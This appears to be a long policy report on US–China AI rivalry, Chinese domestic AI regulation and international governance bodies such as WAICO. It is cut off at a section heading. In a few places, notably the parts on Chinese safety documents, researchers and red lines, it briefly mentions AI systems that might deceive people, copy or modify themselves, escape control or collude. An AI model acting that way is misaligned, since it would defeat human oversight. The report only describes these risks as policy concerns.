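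Some rules would clearly slow companies down. A compulsory two-month wait before each release would use up a quarter to a third of a lead of six to eight months, at least in the products available to customers. The effect on development would be smaller, because a company could train its next model while it waited. Other rules may have very little effect. Abiri cites a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness, and he argues that clear rules can speed up investment by reducing uncertainty. However, factories are a distant comparison for an industry that replaces its products every few months.

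The Accord offers more direct evidence. Six competing companies said they would carry out its controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required". If they mean it, a law requiring the same steps would add little to their burden and would also bind competitors that had not signed. But they may have agreed because nobody can enforce the commitment. The claim that rules slow American firms is therefore strong for training caps and long approval processes, but weak for audits, incident reporting and protection against theft.

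Trump's statement that China has no guardrails is wrong, because Chinese law imposes binding duties on companies that offer AI to the public, including registration and content controls. Douthat objected in the interview that Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state, and Trump partly conceded the point by replying that whatever Xi says is law there. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that rules written to control what a chatbot tells the public may do little to prevent an accident during the training of a much more powerful model. American officials have reason to ask which dangers the Chinese rules address, but the same question is awkward for Washington because the Accord's safeguards for frontier models are voluntary.

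Xi's authority would also affect a bargain, which Trump did not mention. A leader whose word is law could put an agreement into effect quickly, but could reverse it just as quickly, perhaps without any public trace. The United States would therefore need better ways to check Chinese compliance than reading China's statutes.

The claim about a decisive lead has the least evidence. American models have led by about seven months on average since 2023, and the United States has not gained anything like control over China. If China took a lead of the same length, American companies would have far more computing power to help them catch up. Abiri makes a similar point, citing figures in which the performance gap between the two countries' models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Those figures probably exaggerate how close the countries were, for the same reason that Caixin Global's 2.7% did. A lead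 can still be valuable when rivals catch up quickly, because the leader can renew it with each new model, as American companies have done.

The past is a poor guide if AI soon speeds up AI research enough to make a seven-month lead permanent. That possibility is the best reason for American officials to worry about coming second, and Chinese officials can make the same argument.

### Whether dropping safeguards brings security

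Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that states must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters assume that each extra month of speed adds more to national security than oversight could. He thinks this defeats itself when both countries act on it, because each drops safeguards to get ahead, but both end up in roughly the same relative position and facing more dangerous technology. He calls this "mutually assured deregulation", after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

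He sorts the dangers by how soon they might arrive, using a scheme from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. The nearest are cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, which disclosure rules and legal liability could restrain. The next is AI that helps people develop biological weapons, a risk governments could reduce by testing models and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The furthest off is artificial general intelligence that nobody can control, which companies might release too early because they fear coming second. He argues that in each case, a country that removes oversight makes itself less safe, whatever its rival does.

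The American retreat from AI regulation is well documented. Trump revoked several of his predecessor's AI directives and then targeted state laws. There is less evidence of a similar retreat in China, since Beijing has continued to issue binding AI rules while encouraging its companies to compete.

The best reply to Abiri is that both countries would be safer if both regulated, but that this doesn't mean either should regulate alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and under the payoffs in the two-state example, whether a state gains by regulating alone depends heavily on the rule. Suppose both states are racing at a 10% risk of catastrophe, and one adopts safety rules that reduce its chance of winning from 50% to 45%. It is better off if those rules cut the risk of catastrophe by more than about 1.8 percentage points. But if the rules halved its chance of winning, to 25%, they would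 have to remove the whole 10% risk to leave it no worse off, which no state could do alone while its rival's systems were causing part of the danger.

Open-weight Chinese models strengthen the reply. If American companies block their models from helping with a biological weapon, and a Chinese model with the same ability and no such block appears seven months later, the American safeguard has only delayed access to that help. The delay may still be valuable, because governments can use it to tighten DNA screening or repair vulnerable networks. Some safeguards also help a country stay ahead. Better security, for example, makes it harder for a rival to steal a model that cost billions to develop.

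Abiri's argument is therefore persuasive for audits, security, screening and accident reporting, which protect a country even if no other country adopts them. It is much less persuasive for strict limits on development, which probably make sense for the United States only if China accepts them too and each can verify the other's compliance.

### Congress and the commitments Washington accepts

Members of Congress have also used the race to argue for less regulation. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the ban by a vote of 99 to 1.

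Some members of Congress want binding rules instead. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar companies from releasing the most advanced models unless they took part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would not in itself stop a company from training a model, but it would give the government its own test results, which the Accord does not. Democratic control of both chambers from January 2027 may make such a law more likely to pass, although Trump could veto it. A formal treaty with China would be even harder to approve, because it needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

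Of the five kinds of commitment, Washington has clearly accepted talks. It has also agreed in principle to incident notification, though the two governments left the details of the channel to the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent has offered to exchange testing methods, which falls well short of a shared standard because each country could keep using its own tests.

His phrase about human judgment suggests a limit on use, but he described it as another subject for exchanging practices. President Biden went further in 2024, when he and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump has offered no limit on development, and his refusal to let anyone "control and stifle" the technology would rule out most such limits. His stated condition would allow only a limit that bound China equally and preserved the American lead, and Beijing would have little reason to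 accept those terms.

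## What China's leaders want from AI and how they regulate it at home

Xi Jinping tells party officials that China must master AI for itself and spread it through its economy, and that AI must stay controllable. Most of China's binding rules, however, concern the content AI models produce for the public, and do little about the danger of losing control of a very powerful model.

### What Xi has told the party

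Xi has twice made AI the subject of a Politburo study session, where the Communist Party's most senior officials hear a lecture from an expert and a speech from Xi. At the first, in 2018, he described AI as a way of winning the initiative in global technological competition, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. At the second, in April 2025, he spoke of how China could "win superiority in the field of AI", according to the state media summary translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He wanted China to master advanced chips and basic software, and to build AI systems that did not depend on foreign suppliers. He also admitted that China was behind in places, and told officials to "face disparities head-on".

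In the same speech Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". He asked for new laws and for systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It is hard to tell which risks he had in mind. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so "safe" AI could be AI that does not harm its users, that foreigners cannot tamper with, or that does not threaten the party. The summary mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence.

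The Xinhua news agency's report is also only a summary, though it is the fullest public account of what Xi said, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists hosted by Stanford University. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) observed that official media had given considerably less detail about the first session in English than in Chinese.

Xi has since become more emphatic about AI's benefits. In January 2026 he told ministers that it was an "epoch-making technological transformation", but also warned provincial governments against reckless spending, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*. Earlier enthusiasm had left state data centres with unused computing power.

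The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 follows the same priorities. The party's recommendations for it, adopted in October 2025, called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. They also called for full implementation of AI Plus, a State Council programme from August 2025 that promotes AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. AI Plus aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Both targets are for how widely people use AI, so China could meet them with models that are months behind the American frontier.

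China's leaders usually pair promotion of AI with regulation. On 30 July 2026 the Politburo told officials to deepen the AI Plus initiative and, in the same passage, to improve the system for governing AI, Jiemian News reported. Foreign readers who see only the instruction on governance could mistake it for a new concern about catastrophic risks.

### The security minister's six risks

The most detailed official account of what Beijing fears came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency. On 13 September 2026 a magazine published by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, released his article on AI security. Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* lists the six risks he named:

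- hostile forces using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours
- AI that finds software flaws and writes malicious code, which makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier
- foreign intelligence agencies using AI to gather secrets, and Chinese users leaking data through foreign AI products
- countries with a lead in AI using export restrictions, technical standards and closed models to hold others back
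- harm to public order at home, as the technology outruns existing laws and makes it unclear who is responsible for automated decisions
- a change in the nature of war, in which better algorithms may decide who controls the battlefield

Loss of human control over AI is not on the list. The Business Times concludes that Chen sees the dangers mainly in terms of political control, technological independence, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. His article appeared a day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development. It did not mention Amodei's proposal, and there is no sign that the timing was deliberate.

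Chen was more direct about the United States in Chinese than the official English account suggests. In the Chinese text, quoted at length by the finance site JRJ, he says Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a new stage in which AI systems attack and defend against each other. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) leaves out both names and refers only to "some countries and organizations".

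His remedies were a national platform to monitor AI risks, stricter security reviews, faster work on chips and software, and specific laws covering AI from research to use. The platform could in principle monitor frontier models for dangerous behaviour, but nothing in the six risks suggests that this would be its first priority.

### How the binding rules work

China has no single AI law. The CAC and other agencies regulate companies through separate sets of measures, which differ in force and purpose:

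| Rule | Date | Binding? | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI services | August 2023 | Yes | Control of political and other content; also privacy and discrimination |
| Measures for labelling AI-generated content | September 2025 | Yes | Tracing synthetic content, against fraud and rumours |
| Measures for reporting cybersecurity incidents | November 2025 | Yes | Protecting networks, including from attacks that use AI |
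| Rules on human-like AI services | July 2026 | Yes | Protecting users, especially children, from dependence and manipulation |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | No | A wide range of AI risks, including loss of control |

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public usually has to register it first. The law requires this if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and officials interpret that broadly. The company assesses its own model and sends the results to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which reviews them and passes the application to Beijing.

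TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, sets out what the assessment should involve. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "socialist core values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer. It can refuse at most 5% of a set it should answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that avoids every mention of politics.

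If a company finds that its released model is producing illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model, often by further training, and report the matter. Under the labelling measures, companies must also put a visible or audible mark on synthetic content where people could be misled, and a hidden mark in the file's data. Social media platforms check for the hidden marks and warn users when they find them.

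The rules on human-like services cover AI that imitates a personality and forms an emotional bond with its users. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a human take over if someone threatened suicide. It also called for a security assessment once a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These consumer protections resemble proposals in several Western countries, though the draft also repeated the usual bans on content that endangers national security.

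For frontier risk, the biggest gap is that the 2023 measures exempt models a company develops but does not offer to the public. A Chinese company could train a far more capable model and use it internally to speed up its research without registering it. In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (Yao), a scholar at Fudan University describes a Chinese approach of "full-cycle governance" that builds in security from the earliest stages of research. That is a fair account of the ambition, but the registration rules don't yet apply that early.

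### How Chinese documents treat loss of control

The AI Safety Governance Framework deals with the subject most directly. China's national computer emergency response centre wrote version 2.0 with research institutes and companies, under the CAC's guidance. The document describes itself as a technical document of the national standards committee for information security, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The first version, from 2024, raised the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles, but it carries no penalties.

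Even TC260-003 tells companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for models that could help someone make malicious software or biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test for any of these risks, although companies have to show how often their chatbots give unacceptable political answers.

China and the United States therefore both rely mainly on unenforceable documents to address the most serious risks. The White House Accord is more specific than China's guidance about monitoring models during training, but China could more easily make its guidance compulsory. Although TC260-003 was only a technical document, companies followed it because they needed to register. If the CAC added dangerous-capability tests to the registration process, every public chatbot in China would face them without new legislation.

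### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Chinese leaders say openly that they want to lead in AI. The disputed claim is that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence before Washington and use it to dominate the world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge University researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that this claim is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

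Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They point out that much of the lobbying for a race comes from American technology companies, which gain from favourable policies. They compare this lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. They think China isn't obviously talking or acting as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public".

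A secret programme would leave little trace in speeches, and the fact that Chinese companies publish their models is weak evidence against a race, because they do it to win users. China's shortage of chips is better evidence. The country has so little of the world's AI compute that a hidden project on the scale of the leading American laboratories would have to take a large share of its chips from companies that are already short of them.

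Niall Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers, and says that neither is meaningfully regulated. China's laws regulate AI more than this suggests, but the claim is much closer to the truth for frontier development there.

Chinese companies provide the best evidence for his view. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) count Alibaba among the established firms that explicitly aim for superintelligence, citing chief executive Eddie Wu's statement that AGI is the company's primary objective. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company exists to pursue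 AGI.

The state helps fund the industry these companies depend on. In 2024 it created a chip fund of 344 billion yuan, and in January 2025 state investors set up an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan. But this money supports chips, robots and ordinary applications as well as frontier models, so it does not show what the government sees as the final goal. The Politburo gave a stronger hint in April 2023, when it told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, although it can also mean general-purpose AI of the kind that already exists.

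The language of rivalry appears in China as well as the United States. In *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, an April article for the party's theoretical journal, Chen (2026) said that technological competition between great powers had reached the stage of "close-quarters combat". As his main example, he cited with concern the use of AI to identify targets and support decisions in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

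On this evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is probably right about the Chinese state but wrong if extended to Chinese companies. Beijing wants independence from American chips, wide use of AI and a stronger military. Some leading Chinese companies also want AGI, and the government has supported them without publicly adopting that goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh also accepts, in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that it is plausible that AI will at some point let whoever leads in it keep that advantage indefinitely.

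China's position could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. Chen's article shows how that might happen, as a Chinese security official is already citing particular American models as a threat. The case that China is not racing would become much weaker if the government moved scarce chips to a single laboratory or ordered leading companies to stop publishing their best models.

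### Chinese safety researchers and their influence

Some Chinese scientists describe the danger of AI much as their Western colleagues do. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, that today's method of training models on human feedback would very likely fail with superintelligence. He said a country might build the first superintelligence alone but could not make it safe for everyone without international help. He wanted an efficient international body with real power to act, and thought it better to slow down a little than to rush towards disaster.

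Zeng's editors evidently thought the argument acceptable, and an English version of the interview appeared as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). The interview also suited them, because the interviewer blamed "some developed countries" for recklessly pressing the accelerator to the floor and Zeng praised China's own governance proposals. It is good evidence that a scientist can call for a slower pace in the official press. It would be stronger evidence of influence if Zeng had asked Chinese companies in particular to slow down.

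At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, prominent Chinese computer scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in proposing red lines for AI. These included bans on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval and systems that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019, according to the center's June 2026 report on AI in China and the United States. One chapter presents AI safety as a subject for cooperation that the two governments should not neglect, and another compares the countries' paths to AGI.

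Some Chinese scholars do not want to copy Cold War solutions. Su and Jia (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue that comparing AI with nuclear technology obscures differences in how the two work. They add that treating the problem as a new Soviet–American contest leaves out other countries and groups that will affect the outcome. They still want international cooperation on safety, but through different institutions.

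China's AI testing is spread across universities and state institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes, is a network of existing organisations rather than a single agency like CAISI. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of its strongest members. In July 2025 the laboratory's researchers tested models that were then leading but are now several generations old. They looked for dangerous abilities, including hacking, help with biological weapons and self-replication, and reported that none of the models had crossed their red lines.

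Researchers have access to the leadership. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured the Politburo in April 2025, as Gao Wen of Peking University had in 2018, though nobody has published what either advised. On 30 September 2026 *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School, carried *How to tackle ethical challenges by technologies through adaptive governance?* (Yang, 2026), an article on AI agents that might collude with each other. It argued that regulation after the fact struggles to deal with such risks.

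Their influence appears greatest on technical guidance. Warnings about deception and self-replication were common among safety researchers before they appeared in TC260-003 and the Safety Governance Framework, and institutes helped write the framework. Their effect on the leadership's priorities is much harder to see. A year after version 2.0 of the framework made loss of control a guiding concern, the security minister published a list of six risks that did not include it.

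### From control at home to control from outside

China's strict domestic regulation is better evidence that Beijing could carry out an international AI agreement than that it would accept one. If it agreed to notify Washington of serious AI incidents, it would already have part of the domestic reporting system that Triolo thinks such an arrangement needs, because Chinese network operators must report major cybersecurity incidents within hours. That rule would probably cover an AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers, but it might not cover one that escaped its restrictions inside a company's laboratory without damaging a network.

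Whether China would accept foreign inspection is a separate question, because inspection would take away some of the party's power over companies, which registration increases. Inspectors at a data centre might see lists of censored topics, government data, or chips that had reached China despite American export controls. Chen's third risk is that foreigners use AI to collect such information. *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), from the foreign ministry, also describes cybersecurity in the age of AI as an issue of "sovereignty, security and development interests".

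World Journal's *中國國安部長警告* relays comments on Chen's article that Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, made to the New York Times. Gao said Beijing was signalling that it would never trade data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement. This is one scholar's reading of an article written for a Chinese audience, but it fits both the six risks and the domestic rules. If Gao is right, Beijing would rule out intrusive inspection more clearly than other commitments. For example, a warning about an AI-driven attack on a power grid would reveal little data and help with the danger to critical infrastructure, which Chen listed second.

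Outside testing costs Beijing little while Chinese companies publish their best models. It would face a real choice only if those models were closed.

Chinese officials say they want international rules. In Shanghai in July, Xi called for fairer global governance, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reported that in October Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang invited foreign business leaders, including Apple's Tim Cook, to support WAICO. But China designed WAICO, so joining it requires much less trust than accepting a rival's inspectors would.

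A limit on development would also raise Chen's fourth risk. He already accuses countries with an advantage in AI of using national security as an excuse to keep others behind. A ceiling on training that left the United States with most of the world's compute would look to him like another attempt to do this, even if it were meant only to prevent a catastrophe.

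## What China has signed and founded in AI governance

Since 2023 China has signed most of the general statements on AI that governments have negotiated, and in July 2026 it founded its own international organisation. Nothing it has agreed to in doing so limits what Chinese companies may train or lets foreigners check their work. The United States signed similar statements until 2025 but has since rejected several.

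### The record from 2023 to 2026

The table compares the two countries' choices. The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, in 2023.

| Date | Text or body | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Proposed it | No part in it |
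| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| December 2023 | UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | Voted for |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Co-sponsored | Proposed it |
| May 2024 | Ministerial statement of the Seoul AI summit | Did not sign | Signed |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on building AI capacity | Proposed it | Supported |
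| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Signed | Refused |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Proposed it | No part in it |
| August 2025 | UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| February 2026 | REAIM document, A Coruña | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
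| February 2026 | UN vote appointing the scientific panel | Voted for | Voted against |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| July 2026 | WAICO founding agreement | Signed, then ratified | Did not sign |

Apart from the WAICO agreement, none of these texts is a treaty. A government that broke one would be embarrassed at worst.

Supporters of a deal with China most often cite the Bletchley summit, where 28 countries and the European Union met to discuss frontier models. By signing the Bletchley Declaration, China accepted that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. That is stronger language than Beijing usually uses at home, and it is still the best evidence that the Chinese government will acknowledge the danger in writing. But the signatories agreed on little more than the danger and the need to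 keep studying it. The next day a smaller group, which included the United States and Britain but not China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

At the follow-up summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks unless someone reduced them. China sent officials but did not sign. However, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, joined American and European developers in a voluntary promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody else enforces the promise.

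At the UN in 2024, the United States and China each supported the other's resolution on AI. The American resolution dealt mainly with safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one with helping poorer countries build and use AI. Both left out military uses, and the General Assembly adopted both without a vote. The two governments probably agreed so easily because neither had to give anything up.

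In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. A year later in New Delhi, Trump's adviser Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI, but within days the United States endorsed the summit's declaration, along with China and more than 80 others. The declaration consisted of voluntary projects and broad principles. Since the United States endorsed it while rejecting global governance, China's endorsement is weak evidence that Beijing wants global governance.

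### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two permanent AI bodies on 26 August 2025, through a resolution entitled *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a summary of the evidence each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every UN member. The panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond.

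The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, as Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). Spanish diplomats had helped to negotiate it. The UN's record of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, also mentions a vote in which only the United States was opposed, but that vote was on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The United States opposed the panel in February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members. Paraguay cast the other vote against.

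China has therefore supported both bodies more reliably than the United States has. This support is easy to give because neither body can demand information from a government or a company.

### Military AI and autonomous weapons

China endorsed the first REAIM document, a general appeal for responsible use issued at The Hague in 2023, but neither of the next two. The 2024 Blueprint gave more detail on human control and on assessing weapons before use, and about 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and China and the United States were not among them. China has also not endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Apart from Xi and Biden's 2024 exchange on nuclear weapons, China has accepted hardly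 any specific language on military AI.

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In April 2018 China told the other parties that it favoured a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners welcomed this, but China soon made clear that the ban would not cover developing or producing such weapons.

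China's definition narrows the ban much further. In a position paper that year it listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

- they carry enough of a payload to kill
- no human intervenes or has control at any point once they are operating
- nobody can stop them after launch
- they kill regardless of conditions, situations or targets
- they learn from their surroundings and can go beyond what people expected of them

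This definition would not cover a drone that hunts for tanks on its own if it has an off switch or can tell a tank from a bus. Armies have little use for a weapon they can't stop or aim, so China could keep almost any autonomous weapon it is likely to want. In a 2022 paper, China kept these criteria and used them to separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones, which states would only regulate.

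In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and prepare a report. China abstained even on this modest request. The United States voted for it, but in late 2025 voted against that year's resolution. The United States has never wanted a binding ban either, so China has not had to block one. The weapons talks in Geneva work by consensus, and Russia's objections alone have been enough to hold them up.

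### What China proposes

China has set out its own programme for AI governance twice. Xi Jinping announced the first, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October 2023 at a forum for countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure scheme. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for a testing system that sorts AI by risk. It also asks countries to respect one another's sovereignty and supports discussion of an international AI institution within the UN. The initiative opposes using "technological monopolies" and unilateral coercion to disrupt AI supply chains. The US had tightened its controls on chip exports the day before the announcement.

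The Action Plan of July 2025 is longer and more practical. Its thirteen points, published in full in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), start from the idea that AI is an "international public good". Most concern spreading AI through infrastructure, shared data, open-source software and common standards. The section on safety proposes sharing information about threats and setting up emergency responses, both of which an incident channel would need, but it sets no deadline and doesn't say who would do the work.

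By then, both governments were treating the rules for AI as part of their contest. Three days earlier, the White House had published its own AI Action Plan, which includes a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation on the day it released the Action Plan (CGTN, 2026). Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that November, and by June 2026 officials in Beijing were inviting all countries to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). But no country had publicly committed until the signing ceremony, Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*.

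Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). It aims to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". WAICO is not a UN agency. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) relays Caixin's description of it as outside the UN system, which is legally correct. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the ceremony but has no authority over the organisation.

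WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a body that coordinates communications policy among former Soviet states. The Russian business site Klerk (2026) adds joint research, teaching and help in aligning national strategies. WAICO apparently excludes military AI. The news site Zakon.kz (2026) reported that when Kazakhstan's government put the draft agreement out for public comment, it described the purpose as safe development "exclusively for civilian purposes".

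Neither the Chinese ministry's account nor People's Daily's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) explains how WAICO will make decisions, what organs it will have or who will fund it. These details will determine how much control China has. If each member has one vote and a majority can adopt standards, a group of African and Asian members could in principle outvote China. If decisions need consensus, China can block whatever it dislikes, though it may not need to if it pays most of the budget. China already hosts the headquarters and serves as depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and records who has joined.

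The functions that member governments have described for WAICO do not include inspecting laboratories, requiring companies to report accidents or punishing members. It can probably recommend standards and run programmes for countries that want them, but it does not appear able to stop anyone, including China, from training a dangerous model.

### Who joined, and whether the agreement is in force

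The Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026) named all the original signatories. Besides China, they were:

- in Asia, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan
- in Africa, Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia
- in Europe, Belarus, Russia and Serbia
- in Latin America, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela

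Eight more countries signed in Beijing on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November there were 38 signatories.

No member of the G7 group of rich democracies and no EU country signed in July, The Business Times points out in *Waico*. India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which all have serious AI ambitions, were also missing from the first 37 signatories. Most of the countries and international organisations represented at the Shanghai conference after the ceremony had not joined. The conference drew official representatives from 102 of them, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

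WAICO's members include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, which are large democracies that also work closely with Western companies, and Vietnam and Malaysia, which have territorial disputes with Beijing in the South China Sea. Their membership suggests that they expect to gain something and give up little, and that political alignment with China is not the only reason to join. But apart from China, no signatory has a company near the frontier, so even a strict WAICO rule on frontier models would bind only one of the two countries that matter most.

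Signing a treaty shows that a government intends to join, but the treaty usually becomes binding on it only after ratification. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the WAICO agreement on 6 November. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the vote among a dozen items of business that day. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China had been the first to ratify and would keep working to get WAICO into operation, according to Xinhua's Chinese service.

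Russia then accepted the agreement in a government decree that also instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, the broadcaster Vesti (2026) reported on 18 November. It is unclear whether this brought the treaty into force. Klerk gives 26 November first as the date the agreement takes effect and then as the date of the Russian decree. The second is more likely, because a treaty with 38 signatories would not normally take effect with so few ratifications, and China had ratified it less than three weeks earlier. WAICO was therefore probably not yet in force at the end of November 2026.

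### Xi's speech in July

Xi opened the Shanghai conference in person for the first time on 17 July, the day after the signing. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development" and presented it as a response to the Global South, meaning the world's developing countries. He also warned against stretching national security too far in AI, which The Business Times reads as an obvious reply to American policy.

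He promised that, over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, open cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and help 30 countries use Mazu, a Chinese system that warns of dangerous weather. The training is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or about 27 for each of WAICO's other members if nobody else took part. But weather warnings can save lives, and few governments have offered poorer countries anything as specific.

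On safety, Xi said that China would improve its own laws and ethical guidelines to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". These are domestic rules that China writes and enforces itself.

### Inclusive governance or influence

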